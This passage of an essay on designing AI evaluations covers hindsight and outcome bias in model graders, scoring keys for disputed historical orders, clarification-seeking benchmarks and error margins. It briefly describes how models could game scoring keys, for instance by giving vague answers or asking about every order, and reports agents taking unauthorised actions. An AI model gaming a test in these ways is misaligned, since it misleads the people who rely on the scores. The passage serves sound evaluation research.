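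Showing both endings, which may help human markers, does not reliably help models. When Almeida and colleagues showed the models both endings, GPT-4 no longer judged the person more reckless or negligent when the ending was bad, though it still assigned more blame and punishment. For Claude 2.1, the ending's effect on judgments of negligence fell from 5.77 to 1.73, but its effect on blame rose from 4.47 to 6.37. Llama 2 became more sensitive to the ending on five of the six questions.

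### A lesson drawn from bad luck

In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested much newer models in October 2026. The study concerns AI agents that write themselves a lesson after each task and read it before the next one. If a good decision fails by chance, the lesson may lead the agent to avoid similar decisions later.

Nakayashiki created 256 synthetic tasks, such as exporting a night's sales records. Each task offered two interchangeable tools and a log of how reliable they had been. In a sample task, one tool had succeeded in 202 of its last 240 runs and the other in 145. A scripted earlier run used one of the tools, and Nakayashiki marked it a success or a failure regardless of the tool, so the result was no evidence of whether the choice was sensible. A model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then received the log, the earlier result and one saved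 note, and named the tool it would use next.

When the better tool failed by chance, models that read a lesson written from that failure picked the worse tool in 11.6% of next runs. The rate was 0.4% with an irrelevant note and the same with a lesson written from a success. All the models had the log, which still favoured the better tool. A lucky success of the worse tool had hardly any effect, as models picked it again in 0.4% of runs with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note.

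Like the officers whom Lipshitz and Barak studied, the model reacted more to failure than to success, but its instructions may explain this. After a failure, it had to reflect on why the run had failed and propose ways to prevent the failure, which assumes that someone did something wrong.

Nakayashiki also added a short note to the instructions for writing lessons, telling the model to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand and that one outcome doesn't show whether a decision was right. With this note, the rate of bad choices fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. The table shows how often the six most affected of the 11 models chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance.

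| Model | Irrelevant note | Lesson from the failure | Lesson written with the added note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.3% | 39.1% | 33.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 27.7% | 16.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 0.0% | 16.9% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 12.5% | 10.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.0% | 10.5% | 2.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in these comparisons, and Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna did so only slightly more often after a failure. The added note solved the problem for Gemini 3.8 Flash but had no effect on Mistral Large 4, so a designer can't rely on such a note without testing it on the model that will grade.

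A different change lowered the overall rate further, to 3.1%. It gave the model the same instructions after a success as after a failure, and let it write that nothing needed to change. It isn't clear which of the two helped.

Claude models did most of the work on this study, including the design and drafting, and they also came out well in it, so a reader might suspect favouritism. No outside person has reviewed the study, but Nakayashiki published the plan and the analysis code before the experiment, and a fixed rule counted the choices without any judgement by a model.

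### Why this is indirect evidence about grading

No model in Nakayashiki's study gave anyone a mark. Writing a lesson is perhaps the step most like grading, but the study measured which tool the model chose next, and that depended on both how the model wrote the lesson and how it read it. Of the lessons that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote after a chance failure, 67% named the worse tool, yet it never went on to choose that tool. The lesson also mattered only in combination with the reported failure. When models read the same lesson after a success, they chose the worse tool in 0.2% of runs.

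Switching tools after a failure isn't always a mistake, either. In half of the tasks, the log included a note that failures were independent, one-off events. The lesson raised the rate of bad choices by about 4 percentage points in those tasks and by about 18 points in the rest. Only the 4-point rise clearly measures error, because without the note it could be reasonable to suspect that the better tool had broken.

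The study suggests two things to check in a grading prompt. A prompt that asks the grader to "explain where the officer went wrong" presupposes an error, much as the instructions used after a failure do. And if a story has an ending, the packet should make clear whether the recipient could have foreseen it.

### Telling a model to ignore the ending

The simplest remedy would be to tell the grader to disregard the result. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested similar instructions to disregard race and gender. They gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 65 decisions such as whether to approve a loan. Some versions included the applicant's race and gender, and one left them out. The version without them shows how the model answers when it doesn't know these details, which nobody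 can find out about a person who has already been told them.

Race and gender changed GPT-4.1's answers by an average of 3.85 on a logarithmic scale of odds, enough to turn a 50% chance of "yes" into 98%. When the researchers told it to ignore this information, the average distance from its uninformed answer grew to 4.64. When they asked what it would have decided had it not known, the distance grew to 9.24. These instructions did reduce the models' tendency to favour particular groups, though not fully. But the answers moved further from those of a model that truly lacked the information. (A large change on this scale doesn't always turn a "yes" into a "no", because a model may be almost certain both times.)

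Christian and Mazor then put a redacted version of the case into the same conversation and told the model to imagine it had never read the original. This did not work well either, and GPT-4.1's average distance was 7.25.

Sending the redacted case to a fresh copy of the model and passing the copy's answer back worked better. Both models usually adopted that answer and no longer significantly favoured any group, but they sometimes overruled the copy. In a second experiment, the models judged disputes between the user and someone else. GPT-4.1 followed the copy in 83% of cases when the copy sided with the user and in 76% when it did not.

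The mark should therefore come from a session that never receives the ending. The designer should use that mark unchanged, rather than pass it to a model that has the ending and might revise it.

Someone may still need the later facts to catch answers that rely on them. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of medical AI, uses a separate pass with the later evidence to check whether a decision depended on facts unavailable at the time. This pass does not score the decision's quality. The separation makes sense in medicine, since Nakayashiki reports that Matsuura and colleagues (2026) found that models' judgements shifted when they were given complete clinical timelines. For Balaclava, a separate check could flag an answer mentioning that the captured guns never moved, while a session without that fact gives the mark.

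### The same answer with three endings

A designer can directly measure whether a grader is sensitive to endings by having it mark the same answer with a disastrous ending, with a successful one and with none. Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022) used such a design with people in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, giving groups of doctors the same psychiatric case ending in suicide, in homicide or without incident.

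The outcome effect is the mean mark with the successful ending minus the mean mark with the disastrous one. It should be close to zero. Leaving it in marks is better than dividing it by the spread, because some models hardly vary their answers. In one test by Almeida and colleagues, GPT-4 gave a probability of 50% in all 99 valid trials.

Suppose a designer has three answers to the flood note from the previous section. The first sends the crew to the portable pumps on the embankment and cites the word "washing". The second sends the crew to the pumping station and gives no reason. The third asks the controller which pumps he means. For each answer, the designer writes a disaster and a success that could have followed. For instance, the crew that goes to the embankment either saves the pumps or drowns when the bank collapses without warning. The grader marks each combination of answer and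 ending out of 10, and does this 20 times, each in a fresh session. The averages below are invented.

| Answer | Disaster | No ending | Success | Outcome effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embankment, with the reason | 6.0 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 2.1 |
| Station, no reason | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Asks which pumps | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 1.5 |
| Mean | 4.4 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 2.1 |

This grader takes off 1.4 points for a disaster and adds 0.7 for a success, a difference of 2.1 points between the two endings. If its marks for the same answer and ending have a standard deviation of 1.5, the margin of error on that difference is about ±0.5, so chance would not explain it. The result would still cover only three answers, and a real audit should use many more, from several orders.

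An effect of this size can change which answer scores higher. Without an ending, the embankment answer scores 7.8 and the question to the controller scores 6.6. If the embankment answer ends in disaster and the question ends well, the question scores higher, 6.7 to 6.0, although neither answer has changed.

The designer should also look at the separate rows. If a bad ending lowered a grader's mark for one answer and raised it for another, the two effects could cancel in the average and the grader would appear unbiased.

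### A grader that recognises the battle

A grader that recognises the Balaclava order can supply the ending from its training data, even if the ending is left out of the prompt. This makes the ending harder to hide than an applicant's race, which can be kept from a model by leaving it out of the loan application, provided nothing else gives it away. *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that models often drew on later events even when the prompt set an explicit cutoff date.

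A date alone can lead a model to draw on history it remembers. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave 15 models monthly economic figures and asked for predictions. In one condition, the figures were real but misdated by five and a half years. When the false date fell in a crisis, such as late 2008, all six of the newest models made predictions that were more pessimistic than the figures' true dates could account for. A grader that reads "Crimea, 1854" might similarly base its mark partly on a disaster that the packet never mentions.

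Removing names and dates may not remove hindsight if the account was written with the ending in mind. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) compared benchmark summaries of medical cases with reconstructions of what was known when the patient arrived. Models found the diagnosis much more easily from the summaries, and the names of diseases did not explain the gap. The comparison gives only an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because the two kinds of text also differ in other ways. But a historian's packet could also be shaped by knowledge of the outcome.

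The three-ending audit is also misleading when the grader recognizes the order. Suppose the designer repeats it with matching answers to the real Balaclava order, and the average mark is 4.4 with the disastrous ending and 4.5 with no ending. The grader may have drawn on the history both times, in which case the version without an ending wasn't blind, and the small gap doesn't show that the disaster had little effect on the marks. The successful ending doesn't help much, since a grader that recognizes the order may treat that ending as a mistake in the prompt.

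Comparing the marks given without an ending is more useful. If equivalent answers average 5.8 in the flood version and 4.5 under the real names, a likely cause of the gap is that the grader recognised the historical case, though the change of setting may matter too. Almeida and colleagues found that models, like people, treat a breach of a rule's purpose as more serious when the purpose is morally good, and a grader may rate saving a town's pumps as a better purpose than recovering guns. The designer can also use Jia's memory tests and ask the grader, in a separate session, to date the case and say how it ended.

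Remembered endings can skew a comparison between two models because they may affect some marks more than others, as history records the outcome of only one of the possible answers. The Light Brigade suffered heavy losses when it charged down the valley, but we don't know what would have happened on the heights. A grader influenced by those losses will probably be hardest on a model that correctly identifies the captured guns and then follows Nolan's gesture, even though the scoring key should record that answer as disputed.

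The grader should therefore get disguised versions of the packet, the answer and the key, even if the designer has the original. It also helps to ask the grader only narrow questions, such as whether the answer identifies the pumps that could wash away and which words it cites. Remembering the disaster is less likely to affect the grader on these questions than on a rating of the crew leader's judgement. People who don't know the story are better placed to give that rating.

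## Scoring an order whose meaning is disputed

The same order can raise one question that has an accepted answer and another that doesn't. Raglan and Lucan agreed that "the guns" at Balaclava were the captured British ones, but they never agreed on how much freedom the order left Lucan to decline an attack. A test designer can mark an answer about the guns right or wrong, but has to decide what earns credit on the question of Lucan's freedom because it has no established answer.

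Researchers who collect human judgements to train and test models have a similar problem. They ask several annotators to label a text, for instance as sarcastic or not, and the annotators often disagree. The researchers usually keep the majority label and discard the rest. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that this throws away information. Citing a 2021 survey by Uma and colleagues, she writes that researchers have found irreconcilable disagreement in almost every task involving language or images. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement", which implies that only one view can be right when several may be plausible.

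*Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) notes that researchers treat annotators' disagreement either as a range of real beliefs or as a sign that people are having trouble finding one true label. Disagreement about Raglan's intent fits the second description, because he presumably had something in mind and at most one reading of it is true, even if nobody can now prove which. The first description suits judgments of Lucan's conduct, since two fair-minded officers could weigh obedience against caution differently and reach opposite views without either being mistaken.

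The table compares four kinds of scoring key.

| Scoring key | What it rewards | How a model can game it |
|---|---|---|
| One correct reading | Agreement with the designer's verdict | Recall the verdict from history books |
| Set of acceptable readings | Any defensible reading | Give a vague answer that fits several readings |
| Distribution over readings | Knowing how far experts disagree | Spread its answer evenly over every reading |
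| Checklist of conduct | Sensible handling of uncertainty | Call every order ambiguous and ask |

### One reading or several

An answer key with one correct reading works for the question about the guns. But on the question of freedom, it would present the designer's opinion as fact and give no credit to a model that agreed with the half of historians who disagree with the designer.

Accepting a set of readings is fairer, but someone has to decide which readings belong in it. Asking experts to choose the best reading is a poor way to decide, because a reading that everyone considers reasonable may be nobody's first choice. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares this forced choice with asking people to tick every answer they find reasonable, and proves that the forced choices do not, in general, determine which answers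 people would tick. So the designer should ask experts to tick every reasonable reading, and accept any that, say, at least half of them ticked.

The choice of answer key can also change which model ranks first. Guerdan and colleagues had five models rate online comments for toxicity and compared them with human raters. Claude Sonnet 3.5 best matched the majority vote, while Mistral Small did best on a squared-error score based on ticks. The human raters could choose only one answer, so the researchers had to assume how often someone who chose "not toxic or hard to say" would also have ticked "toxic". If they assumed this never happened, Sonnet agreed with people about which comments to block 61% of the time, and Mistral Small 6%. If they assumed it happened 40% of the time, Sonnet agreed 42% of the time, and Mistral Small 100%.

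Having the model write the orders to the two brigades helps prevent vague answers, because a paragraph about Raglan's intent can fit every reading more easily than orders can. The designer should also state the score expected from guessing. If the key accepts two of three readings, a model that picks one at random will be right two-thirds of the time.

### A distribution taken from experts

The designer can record what share of experts chose each reading, rather than choosing one as correct, and ask the model to predict the shares. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest of this kind. In one of its examples, four annotators rated how close "Have you seen an alien craft?" is in meaning to "Have you ever seen an alien?" on a scale from −5 to 5, and gave −3, −1, 4 and 5. Contestants predicted the spread of ratings or each annotator's answer.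 The organisers scored the predicted spreads by their distance from the real ones. For the same purpose, *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) uses a squared-error score, which is easy to calculate by hand.

Suppose ten experts study the Balaclava packet and say how much freedom Raglan meant to give Lucan. Their answers and the models' answers are invented for this example.

| Reading | Experts | Model A | Model B |
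|---|---|---|---|
| Attack to recover the guns, whatever the odds | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Attack only with a good chance of success | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Follow the Russians but do not attack formed troops | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The score is the sum of the squared differences from the experts' shares, so lower is better:

- Model A: (0.6 − 0.5)² + (0.3 − 0.3)² + (0.1 − 0.2)² = 0.01 + 0 + 0.01 = 0.02
- Model B: (1.0 − 0.5)² + (0.0 − 0.3)² + (0.0 − 0.2)² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38

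Both models rank the most popular reading first, so a key with one correct reading would give them the same mark. This key penalises Model B because it gives no weight to how the other half of the experts read the order.

A model that assigns each of the three readings a probability of one third scores 0.05 without reading the order, nearly as good as Model A. Medical schools have met this problem in the script concordance test, in which students judge how far a new fact changes a diagnosis, from −2 to +2, and earn marks by agreeing with a panel of experts. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, calculated that a student who answered 0 every time on a cancer-treatment test would score 52.2, slightly above the 51.6 that real medical students averaged. Random answers would have scored 35.8.

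To fix this, they limited the number of questions on which 0 was the panel's most common answer. The equivalent for orders is to include many on which the experts nearly agree. If the experts split 0.95, 0.05 and 0 across three readings, the model that always gives each reading a third scores 0.57, while one that is certain of the most popular reading scores 0.005.

The panel also needs to be fairly large. As *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) points out, the possible shares depend on how many people answered, so five experts could never produce a share of 0.5. Lubarsky and colleagues cite earlier work that found script concordance scores become unreliable with fewer than ten panel members and that important exams need at least 15. Finding 15 people who know the Crimean War well enough may be difficult, and they will all know how the charge ended.

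Running one model many times does not replace a panel. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models judge the same answers ten times each. On one benchmark, the ten judgements carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

### Why a share of historians is not a probability

The share of experts who choose a reading can differ from the probability that Raglan meant it. If all ten experts choose the same reading but each is only 60% sure of it, the share is 1, but the probability by their own estimates is 0.6.

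Historians' views aren't independent either, because nearly everyone who writes about Balaclava relies on the same orders, letters and speeches, and later historians have read earlier ones. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which concerns people's preferences between chatbots, gives a formula for correlated judgements. It implies that *n* judgements with a correlation of ρ are worth *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. If the correlation between historians were 0.5, twenty of them would be worth 20 ÷ 10.5, or about 1.9, and no number of historians could be worth more than two. If a letter that they all trust is misleading, they will probably all be wrong.

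Published opinions may also be a skewed sample, because a historian has more reason to write a book about a new reading than about the accepted one.

Raglan thought the Russians were leaving, so he may never have considered what Lucan should do if they stayed and fought. The probabilities that he meant each reading could therefore add up to less than 1, whereas the experts' shares add up to 1 because each expert has to choose a reading.

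The designer should therefore ask the model to predict how the panel answered, not how likely each reading is. A model that thinks the first reading 90% likely and the second 10% would score 0.24 against the experts' shares, twelve times worse than Model A, even if it understood the evidence better than the panel did. According to *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026), Baan and colleagues found that the usual checks on whether a model's confidence is justified similarly confuse that confidence with variation among people.

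### A checklist of conduct

A checklist can avoid the question of what Raglan meant. It might give one mark for each of these:

- noticing that the order is ambiguous
- naming the fact that would settle its meaning
- asking for that fact, if there is time
- choosing a step that can be reversed, if there is not

A good answer for Balaclava would mention that the order doesn't cover what the cavalry should do if the Russians stand and fight. It might include a plan to send an officer up to ask Raglan while both brigades move closer to the ridge.

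The key should list which steps count as reversible for each order, because this is harder to judge than it seems. If the cavalry stands still while the Russians drag the guns away, it may never get them back, so even waiting can be irreversible. At Chickamauga, sending a rider to Rosecrans would have been reversible, but pulling the division out of the line was not.

Several recent tests score parts of such a checklist. *ClarEval* (2026) gives coding models ambiguous instructions and measures whether their replies cover the key questions. *A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities* (2026) separately scores whether the model detected the problem, how clear its questions were and how efficiently it resolved it. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) removes a detail from half of its tasks, so the researchers know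 when the model should ask.

No one made a historical order ambiguous by removing a known detail, so whether it needed a clarifying question is partly a matter of opinion. Opinions differ even on invented office tasks. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark of email, calendar and support-ticket requests, most of the human judges agreed that a question was needed on 10 of 13 tasks the researchers had labelled ambiguous, and that none was needed on 40 of 48 others. For historical orders, people who don't know the story should make this judgement before any model is tested.

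A checklist measures prudence more than interpretation. A model could earn all four marks without any idea which guns Raglan meant, so the designer still needs to ask about the guns separately.

### The model that always asks

Including controls is still the main defence against a model that queries every order. Requiring the model to name the fact that would settle the matter also helps, because a stock request for clarification doesn't name that fact.

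Current models ask too little more often than they ask too much. *Task Success Is Not Enough* instructed 11 models to ask about ambiguous requests, but they acted without asking in 38.8% of runs on ambiguous tasks. On clear tasks, they asked needlessly in 2.6% to 17.3% of runs, depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the least likely to act too soon, but it asked the most needless questions. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions on underspecified office tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. This tendency to ask too little could change quickly if developers start training models on tests that reward asking.

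Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) designed a score to prevent this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They withheld three to five necessary facts from each of 300 programming and database tasks and let models ask for them. On the database tasks, four models succeeded 86% to 91% of the time when they had all the facts, but 5% to 39% when they had to ask. The score, Ask-F1, combines precision, the share of questions that were relevant, with recall, the share of missing facts that the questions obtained. An agent that obtains 80% of the missing facts by asking fifty questions, of which 8% are relevant, scores only 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 ÷ (0.08 + 0.80), or 14.5%.

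Scoring questions by F1 works well when a model can ask many questions about one task, but it would work less well on a set of orders with one question each. Suppose 20 ambiguous orders need a question and 20 controls don't. A model that asks about all 40 has 100% recall and 50% precision, for an F1 of 0.67. A more discriminating model that asks about 12 of the ambiguous orders and 4 of the controls has 60% recall and 75% precision, also for an F1 of 0.67.

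It is better to report the two rates separately, as *Ambig-DS* (2026) does for data-science tasks. The model that always asks would have a question rate of 100% on both ambiguous orders and controls, while the other model's rates would be 60% and 20%. *Ambig-DS* also limits the model to one question of under 50 words, which stops it from listing everything it might want to know.

Asking for clarification should also have a drawback in the scenario. *Task Success Is Not Enough* tested telling three models to stop and ask before risky actions. Their unauthorised actions fell by 52% to 71%, but they also completed 13 to 17 percentage points fewer tasks. If Lucan's messenger needs twenty minutes to reach Raglan and return, the packet should include this so that the model has to weigh the value of an answer against the delay.

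### How much twenty orders can show

Whichever key the designer chooses, the number of orders limits what the score can show. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error of a percentage, which measures how much the score would vary from one random sample of items to another. For a model that gets 70% of 20 independent orders right:

- standard error = √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 20) = 0.102
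- 95% margin = 1.96 × 0.102 = 0.20, or ±20 percentage points

The model's true rate could therefore be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the approximation behind this range usually gives margins that are too narrow for small benchmarks. An exact calculation for 14 right out of 20 gives a slightly wider range of 46% to 88%.

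A designer might hope to do better by writing ten variants of each order, with new names, settings or wording. This produces 200 items, and if they were independent the margin would be about ±6 points. But a model that misunderstands one version of the Balaclava order will probably misunderstand most of the others. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains the standard correction. The within-group correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between groups, here between one order and another. If it is 0.5:

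- design effect = 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5
- effective number of items = 200 ÷ 5.5 = 36
- 95% margin = 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 36) = 0.15, or ±15 points

So 180 extra items narrow the margin from 20 points to 15. Writing a hundred variants of each order would hardly narrow it further, because with this correlation 20 orders can never give more precision than 40 independent items.

The real correlation may well be higher than 0.5. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found a correlation of about 0.74 between school mathematics problems written from the same template. A model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation across samples of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on maintaining industrial equipment, found a correlation of about 0.9 between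 questions based on the same rule. Correcting for this widened the margin of error from ±1.2 points to ±7.5, and the top three models were no longer distinguishable. With correlations of 0.74 and 0.9, the 200 order items would give about as much information as 26 and 22 independent items, respectively.

Some related items are less similar. Qiu found a correlation of only about 0.03 between programming tasks from the same software project. Variants of one order are probably more like problems from one template, but a designer can measure the correlation in a small trial instead of assuming it.

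If the test is limited to 200 items, it would be better to use 40 orders with five variants each. With a correlation of 0.5 between variants of the same order, the 200 items would give about as much information as 67 independent ones, for a margin of error of ±11 points. Flipped twins are still worth writing, but each pair should count as one order.

The orders themselves are also easy to overcount. In Qiu's first analysis, many templates that seemed separate turned out to be easier and harder versions of the same original questions. Lucan's third and fourth orders are not independent items either, because they share a sender, a battlefield and a dispute, and training data that covers one also covers the other. A margin of ±10 points would take about 81 orders that are independent in this stricter sense.
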